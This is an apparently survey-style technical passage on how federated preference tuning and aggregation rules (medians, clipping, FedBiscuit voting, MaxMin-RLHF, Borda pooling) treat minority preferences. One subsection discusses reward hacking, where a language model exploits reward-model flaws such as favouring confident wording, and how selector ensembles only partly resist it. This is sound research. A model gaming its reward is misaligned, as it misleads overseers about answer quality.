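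A small gradient means that training has settled, but the clients may still be pulling in different directions. Take a contested pair on which 70% of clients prefer A and 30% prefer B, with equal weights. Let p be the share of people who prefer A according to the model's DPO scores. The DPO loss makes each client pull harder the more the model disagrees with it: those who prefer A pull with strength 1 − p, and those who prefer B with strength p. The pulls balance when

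0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p

which gives p = 0.7. Each client in the minority is then pulling more than twice as hard as each client in the majority, yet the overall gradient is zero. The average has estimated the split correctly.

### How a median silences three clients in ten

A single faulty or malicious client can shift an average by any amount if it sends a large enough update. Engineers therefore replace the average with robust aggregation rules, which limit the effect of outliers. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, a trimmed mean drops the most extreme values before averaging, and Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours.

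Suppose seven clients push a parameter by +1 and three push it by −1. The mean is 0.4, so the three still reduce the update. The median is 1, the same as it would be without them. A trimmed mean gives 0.5 if it drops one value at each end, 0.67 if it drops two and 1 if it drops three. Krum also returns 1. Under a median, the 70% set the direction of every update on the contested pair, however large the 30%'s updates are, so p keeps rising towards 1 instead of stopping at 0.7.

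According to *Fairis* (2026), a paper on attacks that make a model unfair, these rules rest on the assumption that malicious updates are statistical outliers. An attacker trying to make the model unfair can stay within the normal range and go unnoticed, while an honest client with an unusual opinion stands out. Taik and colleagues warn that a system may exclude a client from later training after wrongly flagging them as an attacker. They want developers to compare the harm of excluding a legitimate client with the harm of missing a real attack.

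Some fairness methods enlarge the updates of clients whom the model serves badly, which makes these honest clients look even more suspicious. *FUSE* (2026) points out that a filter then can't distinguish them from attackers by the size of their updates. Its filter also checks the direction of the updates, using a small trusted dataset. It still rejected up to 9.7% of the honest updates that the fairness method was meant to protect, depending on the benchmark.

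The best measurements of who loses out under robust rules come from hospital data. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) simulated federated training of simple patient and image classifiers on real medical data, split by the institution that collected it. Every hospital was honest in the runs described below.

| Data and rule | Equal weights: overall accuracy | Equal weights: worst-served hospital | Weights by data size: overall accuracy | Weights by data size: worst-served hospital |
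|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, mean | 70.9% | 66.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |
| Heart disease, median | 72.8% | 69.8% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Skin images, mean | 49.6% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Skin images, median | 44.3% | 37.1% | 48.9% | 33.5% |

When the hospitals' updates were averaged, weighting them by data size hurt the worst-served hospital in the heart data but helped it in the skin data. Large hospitals probably send updates with less noise, which can benefit every hospital. Combining size weights with a median gave the worst-served hospital its poorest results in both datasets.

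The reason is clearest in the skin data, where one centre holds 53.4% of the images. A weighted median picks the value that splits the total weight in half, so when one client has more than half of the weight, the median is always that client's value. The largest centre therefore determined the entire model, and the other five had practically no influence. Accuracy on the second-largest centre's patients fell from 74.3% with a weighted average to 43.1% with the weighted median. In the heart data no hospital had a majority, but the smallest, with 6% of the patients, still had no influence.

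With equal weights, the rules disadvantaged small hospitals in only some cases. The median and similar rules reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data, that was the smallest hospital, which kept about half of its normal influence under the median. In the skin data, it was the largest. The smallest skin centre gained influence, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under a rule related to the median.

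A group with minority preferences is by definition unusual on contested pairs, so it is at greater risk than a small hospital. How much influence it loses would depend on the aggregation rule. Krum compares whole updates, and people who disagree about religion may agree about most other things, which could keep their updates close to everyone else's. A coordinate-wise median is computed separately for each parameter, so it can discard their values where they differ.

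Robust rules reduce the damage from corrupted updates. When one hospital sent corrupted updates, the unweighted average lost 9.4 points of accuracy on the skin images, while the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. Malkani recommends keeping size weights out of the step that filters updates, and found that an unweighted rule that clips updates lost almost no accuracy when no hospital sent corrupted updates.

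### Clipping and privacy noise

Computing a median requires seeing each client's update separately, which secure aggregation on phone networks prevents. Those networks more often rely on differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from a model about whether a particular person took part. Each phone clips its update, shrinking it if it exceeds a set size, and the system adds random noise to the total.

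Clipping limits the most dissatisfied clients first. On the contested pair, the 30% hold the model at p = 0.7 only by pulling with strength 0.7 each. If the system caps every pull at 0.3, the balance becomes

0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × 0.3

and p rises to 0.87. The model now learns an 87–13 split from a 70–30 population. The majority's pulls are below the cap, so clipping doesn't affect them. A lower cap moves the result further in the same direction, towards what a median would produce.

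Noise is unbiased, but it can hide weak signals. If it typically shifts a total by 20, it hardly matters when 500 clients have sent similar updates, though it can completely hide a preference that only 20 clients have expressed.

Researchers have observed this kind of harm since 2019, when *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* found that clipping and noise reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups in image and language tasks. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy and fairness, notes that the 2019 experiments covered both centralized and federated training. Like the example above, *Privacy at a Price* (2024) explains the harm by differences in gradient size, since clipping removes more from groups with larger gradients.

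*Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) separated the effects of the two steps. It simulated federated training of a small network to recognize handwritten digits in three styles: black pen, blue pen and chalk on a blackboard. The gap is the largest difference between accuracy on any one style and overall accuracy.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 96.0% | 13.4 points |
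| Clipping only | 94.6% | 16.6 points |
| Clipping and noise, small population | 80.7% | 40.9 points |
| Clipping and noise, population 100 times larger | 95.1% | 15.7 points |
| Clipping and noise, population 1,000 times larger | 95.1% | 15.3 points |

The two rows with larger populations also used 2,000 clients per round instead of 100. A system with millions of phones can hide one person with relatively little noise, so most of the extra harm disappears at that scale, but the gap of about 15 points remains. Privacy noise is a more serious threat to minorities in a small federation, or in a model trained separately for a small language.

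Developers can reduce the damage by treating groups differently. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) adjusts the clipping limit for each group, so that clipping doesn't affect a group with large gradients more than others. The digit experiment instead added a penalty that keeps growing while any group's accuracy is too far from the overall accuracy. Each device reports how well the model does on its own group's examples, but the server receives only noisy totals, so it can correct for differences between groups without a record of who belongs to them.

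With the largest population, this penalty cut the gap from 15.3 to 7.3 points and lowered overall accuracy from 95.1% to 92.7%. With the small population, the noise overwhelmed the signal meant to guide the correction. The gap shrank to 1.5 points, but only because accuracy fell to 9.3%, about the rate for guessing randomly among ten digits.

Using the same method for preferences would require each phone to record which group its owner belongs to. But people who hold the less common preference on a contested pair may not share an age, religion or region that a phone could record.

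## FedBiscuit: groups of clients vote on the better answer

A server can also group clients by what they prefer, without records of their age, religion or region. FedBiscuit, a method by Wu and colleagues, divides clients into equal-sized groups and trains one small model per group to pick the better of two answers. A majority vote among these models decides which answers the language model learns to give. A minority may therefore get a model that reflects its view, but the other models can still outvote it every time.

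### One selector

The simpler version, FedBis, trains only one of these models, called a selector. A selector reads two answers together and outputs "A" or "B". This takes less computation than a reward model, which scores the answers separately, so a device must hold the calculations for both in memory during training. Each client trains on every comparison twice, once in each order, so that the selector doesn't learn to favour whichever answer comes first.

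The clients' comparisons train the language model only indirectly, through the selector. After the federated rounds, the language model writes two or more answers to each of the server's prompts, and the selector picks the better answer in every pair. The server then tunes the language model on these choices with DPO. FedDPO instead tunes the model on the clients' own pairs, which may be unlike what the model would write. Wu and colleagues suggest that this explains FedDPO's weaker results.

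The labelling step discards the size of any disagreement. If 80% of the clients' comparisons favour A, a well-trained selector gives A a probability of 80%, but the server records only that A won. A pair that splits the clients 51–49 gets the same label. If DPO trained on the clients' choices with β at 1, the model could still give B 20% of the time. When the label is always A, the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing that probability down until training ends.

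### Several selectors with equal groups

FedBiscuit trains U selectors, with U odd so that the vote can't tie. Its objective is

minimize: Σ p_m · min_u F_m(φ_u), where group sizes differ by at most one client

F_m(φ_u) is client m's loss under selector u, and p_m is the client's weight. Only the best-fitting selector counts for each client, so two opposed camps can each have a selector that suits them instead of sharing a compromise. Training works as follows:

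1. The server trains the selectors one after another for 50 rounds each, on clients drawn at random. This warm-up makes the selectors slightly different from one another.
2. The server sends every selector to every client. Each client measures its loss under each one, using comparisons it has set aside, and joins the selector with the lowest loss.
3. The server caps the most popular group at an equal share of the clients and moves the surplus to selectors that fit them less well. It repeats this until the groups are equal.
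4. In each later round, the server draws some clients at random, and each one trains its own group's selector. The server regroups everyone every 50 or 100 rounds.

Wu and colleagues balance the groups because a selector with few clients may fit only those clients, and a selector with none stays untrained. An untrained selector would add bad judgments to the vote, but removing it would leave the language model fewer selectors to satisfy. They also want to avoid selectors biased towards "a small specific group", although such a group could be a minority with its own view. Equal groups have a democratic justification, because each selector has one vote and, without the cap, a group of five clients could count as much as a group of fifty.

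The grouping step would be difficult on a phone network. The server must reach every client each time it regroups, and must store which group each client belongs to. A phone that is offline during regrouping can't report its losses, and the server can't assign devices to groups if the network gives them no identifiers.

### How far a group can move its selector

The number of clients training a given selector varies from round to round. An ordinary average of the returned models would let a single client replace the whole selector whenever nobody else from its group was drawn. FedBiscuit therefore keeps part of the old selector:

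new φ_u = (1 − Σ p_m) · old φ_u + Σ p_m · φ_u^m

The sums cover the clients from group u that the server drew in this round, and φ_u^m is client m's trained copy. If those clients hold 3% of the total weight, the selector moves 3% of the way towards their copies.

This makes training stable but very slow. In the summarization experiment, the server draws 5 of 53 clients per round, who hold 9.4% of the weight on average. With three selectors, each moves about 3% of the way per round, so the 350 rounds after the warm-up amount to roughly 11 full steps. Each selector took 50 full steps during the warm-up, which used randomly mixed clients. With 200 clients and 10 per round, the later rounds amount to only about 6. The published algorithm also lists a server learning rate, which could enlarge these steps, but the update formula doesn't use it. If the software follows the formula, the random mix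 of clients shaped the selectors much more than the groups they are supposed to represent.

### A dissenting fifth

Even if the grouping works perfectly, the vote can discard a minority's preferences. Suppose 20 of 100 clients prefer B on a set of contested pairs and the other 80 prefer A. With five groups of 20, the 20 who prefer B can fill one group and train a selector that always picks B. The other four selectors outvote it on every contested pair, so the language model trains only on labels that favour A. FedBis would have produced the same labels, because A also has 80% support in the combined data.

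With three groups, the dissenters are in a group with 13 or 14 people from the majority. They make up about 60% of that group, so its selector still picks B and is outvoted 2 to 1. If there were only 15 dissenters, they would be outnumbered in their own group, and B would lose 3 to 0. The label is the same each time and doesn't record how close the vote was.

The vote can also go against the majority, as it can with electoral districts. If 33 of the 100 clients prefer B and three of the five groups of 20 contain 11 of them each, B wins 3 to 2. Grouping like-minded people makes this less likely, but FedBiscuit groups clients by their average loss over all their comparisons. People who disagree about religion may land in the same group because they ask about similar topics or like the same writing style.

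### Results on summaries and questions

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on two public datasets with 500 rounds of training. For summaries of Reddit posts, each of 53 real annotators became a client, and 5 of them took part in each round. Their contributions ranged from a single comparison to 12,985, or 14% of the total, so groups with equal numbers of clients could hold very unequal amounts of data. For question answering, the researchers divided another Reddit dataset by topic among 200 simulated clients.

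The summary scores below show how often a judge model, Auto-J, rated the language model's summary above a human-written one. The question-answering scores show how often GPT-4 Turbo rated the language model's answers above GPT-4's, adjusted for length. The two language models were Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2, with 7 billion.

| Test | Gemma, one selector | Gemma, three | Gemma, five | LLaMA-2, one selector | LLaMA-2, three | LLaMA-2, five |
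|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen-2 selectors | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Summaries, Gemma selectors | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, LLaMA-2 selectors | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Questions, Reddit prompts, two answers each | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Questions, Reddit prompts, four answers each | 3.7% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
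| Questions, safety prompts | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

Both methods beat the untuned Gemma and LLaMA-2 models, which scored 67.3% and 76.8% respectively on summaries and 2.4% and 4.8% on questions. With the same two models, FedDPO scored 49.0% and 77.0% on summaries and 3.3% and 5.0% on questions. Labelling the model's own answers with a federated selector therefore seems to work.

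The case for using several selectors is much weaker. On summaries, one selector did best in four of the six combinations, and three selectors beat five in all six. Wu and colleagues explain that the annotators met from time to time to reach a consensus, so they disagreed too little for grouping to help. The training budget could also explain the results, because the selectors share 2,500 client updates, so each of five selectors gets only 500.

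On question answering, using several selectors scored higher than using one in seven of twelve comparisons. Each score has a reported margin of error of around 0.3 points, and the resulting ranges overlap in all but one comparison, which the single selector won. The results are too close to show that either method is better.

An earlier version of *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that voting had a clear advantage on summaries. With LLaMA-2 as both the selector and the language model, the win rate was 80.7% for FedBiscuit and 71.4% for FedBis. In the final version, FedBis is slightly ahead with the same models. The researchers prepared the language model differently before tuning in the two versions, so the ranking appears to depend on such details.

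Neither version reports results for individual clients or groups. A judge model that scores overall quality can't show whether 20% of clients got answers they disliked. The selectors' instructions also describe quality the same way for everyone. Question-answering selectors, for instance, must look for a helpful response that is "precise, concise, and casual". Training can teach a selector a different standard, but all of them start from the same one.

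The question-answering data is also a poor source of minority opinion. Its labels are based on how many likes each answer received on Reddit, so they already favor the majority's preference. The simulated clients differ in the topics of their data, but none represents a person with consistent tastes. The 2024 version acknowledged that public datasets may miss how much real clients differ, and that a selector forced to pick one answer doesn't account for pairs of similar quality.

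### Tests with clients who disagree

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested FedBiscuit on 40 simulated clients with deliberately different preferences. The clients formed four groups, each preferring either elementary or PhD-level answers and either humorous or serious ones. The researchers used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and skipped the vote, letting each client use the selector that fitted it best.

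Each group had ten clients, so FedBiscuit's equal clusters could have matched the true groups exactly. But the selectors predicted clients' choices 68.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for models trained centrally on each true group. Guessing would give 50%, so the selectors had specialized only partly. The slow update rule may be one reason, because with these settings the rounds after the warm-up amount to about 10 full steps.

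Kim and colleagues also tried groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5. Dividing these clients into four equal clusters means putting some people from the larger groups in with the smaller ones. Average accuracy still rose, to 78.5%, but 30 of the 40 clients belonged to the larger groups, so the average could be high even if results for the other ten were poor. On data from 34 of the real Reddit annotators, FedBiscuit's selectors scored 59.1%, slightly below the 60.8% of a single federated model. This supports the explanation that these annotators disagreed too little for grouping to help.

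*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how a minority fares after the language model is tuned. Each of its ten simulated clients held either only helpfulness comparisons or only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o judged the tuned model's answers against those of a frozen baseline. When the share of helpfulness clients fell from 80% to 20%, FedBiscuit's win rate on helpfulness fell from 51.2% to 44.2%. Its win rate on harmlessness fell from 78.2% to 70.2% when the share of harmlessness clients fell by the same amount.

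So being in the minority lowered each side's score by only 7 or 8 points. But this experiment is easier than the example with 20 dissenters, because helpfulness and harmlessness don't conflict on every prompt. For example, clients who care about harmlessness needn't object to a clearer recipe. Koo and colleagues also treat FedBiscuit as producing a single reward model, so their figures don't show whether any selector learned the minority's view before the vote. Their own method, which adapts the model to each client, scored at least 12 points higher than FedBiscuit on both measures at each of these splits.

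### The case for voting: reward hacking

Wu and colleagues present the vote more as a way to resist reward hacking than as a way to represent people. In reward hacking, a language model earns better scores by exploiting a flaw in the reward model without giving better answers. For example, a model might learn that one selector favours confident wording. If the other selectors don't share this flaw, they can outvote that selector.

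The argument is strongest when selectors make independent mistakes. If each selector picks the better answer 70% of the time, a vote of three is right 78% of the time and a vote of five 84%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for averaging the rewards from n imperfect reward models. If their errors have no overall bias, the loss from using them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the outcome closer to the result that bias would produce.

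FedBiscuit's selectors probably share many flaws, since they start from the same pretrained model and differ only in a small number of added parameters. In the 2024 version, the vote matched annotators' choices 70.5% of the time and the single selector 70.4%, while a centrally trained selector reached 73.1%. If the voting selectors had made independent mistakes, the vote should have beaten the single selector by much more, unless each voting selector was considerably worse than the single one.

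The 2024 version contains some evidence for resistance. As training continued, the answers chosen by FedBis and by the centrally trained selector first improved and then got worse, whereas FedBiscuit's were still improving after 500 rounds. But FedBiscuit divides client updates among three selectors, so by round 500 each has received only as many as the single FedBis selector has by round 167. FedBiscuit's answers may therefore get worse with more training. The results also show how answers changed as the selectors trained, not as a language model learned to exploit them.

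Experiments elsewhere suggest that combining reward models into an ensemble reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which Wu and colleagues cite in support of their design, examined several real reward hacks that ensembles failed to prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluator models gave a language model a smoother reward for solving maths problems than a single evaluator did, but with extended training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

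Majority voting protects against reward hacking, but it also discards minority views. When one selector in five disagrees, it may be flawed or it may accurately represent 20 people who want something else, and the vote overrules it either way. A server could instead train on the share of votes, so that a 4–1 result counts as 80% support for answer A. With β at 1, the language model could then keep giving answer B a fifth of the time, but an answer that one selector wrongly preferred would gain the same share. With β at 0.1, B would almost disappear even with this change.

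## MaxMin-RLHF and other rules for combining conflicting preferences

FedBiscuit's majority vote can discard a minority's view on every contested pair. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model on them. MaxMin-RLHF instead learns a reward model for each group and tunes the language model to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. This can protect a small group far better than pooling if the developer can find the groups, learn what each one wants and compare scores between them.

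### What pooling does to disagreement

When people choose between only two answers, a pooled reward model scores the more popular one higher. With three or more, it doesn't always follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning when a random person compares it with another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

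Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the comparisons left out C, which nobody ranks first, the model would score A highest.

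People can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who give feedback may have an incentive to do this.

The Borda count measures how often an answer wins but not how much each person gains or loses from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 0.05 points of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 0.9, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 0.14 but loses 80% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that leave it out.

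Pooling does less harm when opinions vary in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The Pell Grant example breaks this assumption because the grant matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if people always pick the answer they like more, no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons.

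### How much benefit the comparisons can hide

Real choices reveal something about how strongly people prefer one answer to another, because people choose less consistently between answers they like almost equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyzed how much this helps. They apply the Bradley-Terry model to each person separately. A person's score for an answer is b times a utility between 0 and 1, where b sets how reliably people pick the answer they like more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable average utility.

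If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

The limit is 1.08 for b = 1, 2.53 for b = 5 and 5.00 for b = 10. It rises with b because more reliable choices carry less information about how strongly people feel.

In the proof, a small minority strongly prefers one answer. For example, 20% of people might value answer S at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value S at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With b = 5, the minority picks S 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so S wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The data therefore don't distinguish S from the other answers, even though S has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08. If there are many answers, a method will probably miss S and lose about 60% of the achievable average utility.

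Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for finding a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion matches the lower limit exactly. For large b, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about b, twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially when the tuned model has to stay close to the original.

In the example behind the exponential result, comparisons with a third answer raise the score of an answer that only a tiny minority likes above that of an answer the large majority likes a little. Pooling can therefore err in a minority's favour as well as against it.

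Low distortion doesn't protect minorities either, because it concerns only the average. On a pair that splits people 60–40, NLHF gives the majority's answer every time unless the KL limit prevents it. In the three-answer example, NLHF would pick A, which 40% of people rank last.

### Training for the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first prove that one reward model can't fit groups that disagree. Suppose 80% of comparisons come from a group that picks A 90% of the time, and 20% come from a group that picks A 10% of the time. The pooled model learns a rate of 74%, 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's. A group's distance from the pooled rate is always (1 − η) times its distance from everyone else's average, where η is the group's share of the comparisons.

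Their main theorem extends this to the tuned language model. Compared with a model tuned for it alone, a group loses at least

constant · ε(1 − η) / β²

Here ε measures how distinct the group's preferences are, and β is again the penalty for moving away from the original model. Small, distinctive groups have the largest guaranteed loss. The proof sketch starts from the square of the difference in rewards, which suggests that ε(1 − η) should be squared too. Squaring it would lower the guaranteed loss without changing which groups lose most.

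Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward model. But any language model that gives everyone the same answers must disappoint some of the people who disagree, and MaxMin-RLHF also produces only one language model. What it changes is how the groups share the disappointment. It works as follows:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
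2. An algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on its own people and repeats step 2 until the groups settle.
4. The reward models score the language model's answers, and the system finds the group with the lowest average score.
5. Training raises that group's score, and the system returns to step 4.

The objective is

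maximize: min_u [average of r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward model for group u. The grouping resembles FedBiscuit's, but the groups don't have to be equal in size, and the published method needs all the comparisons in one place, labelled by person. A group with 5% of the people can direct all of the training for as long as it has the lowest score.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% for short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' preferences hardly conflicted, though. A short, positive review could satisfy both, because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about tone.

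A larger test used Tulu2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 simulating the users. Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how well a single reward model predicted two groups' choices as one group shrank.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

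When the ratio of majority to minority was only 2:1, the model did no better than guessing for the minority. At 10:1 it did worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned the majority's opposite preferences.

They then tuned language models for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original Tulu2. With a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio, the tuned models won on average 55.0% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.4% by the minority's. Models tuned with MaxMin-RLHF won 56.6% and 57.2% of the time, respectively.

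That comparison favors MaxMin-RLHF, whose reward models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size. A single reward model also trained on equal groups had win rates of 55.2% and 52.9%, which reduces MaxMin-RLHF's advantage to 1.4 and 4.3 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### A dial from the minimum to the maximum

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the worst-off group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. For N people or groups with scores r₁ to r_N, the combined score is

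(1/α) · log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

At α = 0, the combined score is the plain average. As α falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the minimum, and as α rises, it approaches the maximum.

Suppose answer X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for three groups, and answer Y scores 0.6 for all three.

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.900 | 0.600 | X |
| Average (α = 0) | 0.667 | 0.600 | X |
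| α = −1 | 0.609 | 0.600 | X |
| α = −5 | 0.408 | 0.600 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.600 | Y |

The winner changes at an α of about −1.15. Lowering α gives more weight to whoever is worst off. For small improvements to X, the third group's gains count for a third of the total at α = 0, half at α = −1 and 94% at α = −5.

Park and colleagues justify the family by six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision:

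- Monotonicity: an answer's combined score rises if someone's score for it rises and nobody's falls.
- Symmetry: swapping two people's scores makes no difference.
- Continuity: very small changes in the scores can't cause a jump in the result.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who score two answers equally don't affect which of the two wins.
- Translation independence: adding the same amount to everyone's scores doesn't change the winner.
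- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: shifting some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the gap between them larger, doesn't lower the combined score.

The transfer principle holds only when α is zero or negative. At α = 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.61, which ranks higher than two equal scores of 0.55, which combine to 0.55. A developer who accepts all six axioms therefore rules out positive values of α, which lean towards the maximum.

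The pure minimum also has problems. If one group scores 0.1 whatever the model does, and no other group scores lower, every answer has the same minimum and the other groups' preferences can't affect the choice. The minimum also picks scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 over 0.55, 0.95 and 0.95, so two groups lose 0.35 each to spare the third a loss of 0.05. Even at α = −5, the second set of scores wins, by 0.72 to 0.60. *APPA* (2026), which adapts the groups' weights during federated training, also warns that optimizing only for the worst-off group can stall learning.

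A similar parameter can guide whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that a developer who spends a limited budget to maximize average benefit can leave some groups' basic requirements unmet, even when the budget could have met them all. Setting the parameter low enough produces the allocation that is best for the worst-off group. The axioms don't determine the value of either parameter, and in the example the choice between −1 and −5 changes which answer everyone gets.

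### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF can help a group only if the group's reward model has learned what its members want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it nearly as well as the majority.

Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its model's error bound is about ten times as large as that of a model trained on all 10,000. Training may then focus on raising a score that barely reflects what the group wants.

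The earlier losses of data therefore matter even under a rule that ignores group size. In the earlier example, gaps in volunteering, enrolment and participation cut a 20% minority to 6.5% of the training signal. The minority's share would fall from the threshold that Mukherjee and colleagues found to far below it.

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, lets groups learn from one another. It writes the reward for group u as

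r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B w_u⟩

φ is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and answer. B reduces it to a few features that people in general care about, and w_u records how much group u cares about each feature. Everyone's comparisons help to train B, so a small group has to supply only enough data to set its own few weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated groups, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the film task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted mostly positive ones that were also fairly short. In the maths task, both groups cared somewhat about correctness, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained on the true preferences reached 0.81 on films and 0.41 on maths.

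| Minority share | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. In the maths task it did slightly worse once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data to train its own reward model. The groups in both tests had a criterion in common, which suits the method. A minority whose concern nobody else shares would still depend on its own comparisons.

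The theory looks too optimistic here because it gives every group an error that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. A group that has supplied almost no comparisons can't have accurate weights, however many the other groups supply.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (ICLR 2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues also object to pooling preferences at the reward stage. They call a procedure fair if it keeps different preferences distinct while the reward model learns. Their method, PA-RLHF, optimizes separately for each pattern of preferences. In a controlled test without noise, it raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-aligned groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that averaging can hurt groups even when the labels contain no errors, but it doesn't show how to combine the separate rewards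 when one language model has to serve everyone.

All of these methods need a way to tell whose comparisons belong together. *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that pooled comparisons can't reveal both the make-up of the groups and what each group wants, however large the sample.

### Giving each view its share

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't try to recover the groups. They train a set of reward functions, each with a weight, and ask that for any two answers the total weight of the functions that prefer A should match the share of people who prefer A. They measure the error as

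average of (weight for A − share of people for A)²

When people split 60–40 between options A and B, a single reward function can only represent a 100–0 split by ranking one option higher, so its error is at least 0.4. Ten equally weighted functions can match the split exactly if six of them rank A higher. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they add one function at a time to reduce the remaining error. In their experiments, these sets had a lower error than the best possible single function.

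The developer then tunes a separate language model with each reward function. The developer can show users a range of answers from these models, can let users pick a model, or can choose one at random in proportion to its weight.

Random choice gives a minority its share but pleases fewer people overall. On a pair that splits people 70–30, always giving the majority's answer pleases people 70% of the time. Proportional sampling gives the minority its preferred answer 30% of the time, but pleases people only 58% of the time overall. Letting users pick a model could please everyone if each user has a model that suits them, but calibration doesn't guarantee that. If 30% of people are in the minority on each of two issues, we can't tell from the comparisons whether they are the same people, so a user may not find a model that agrees with them on both.

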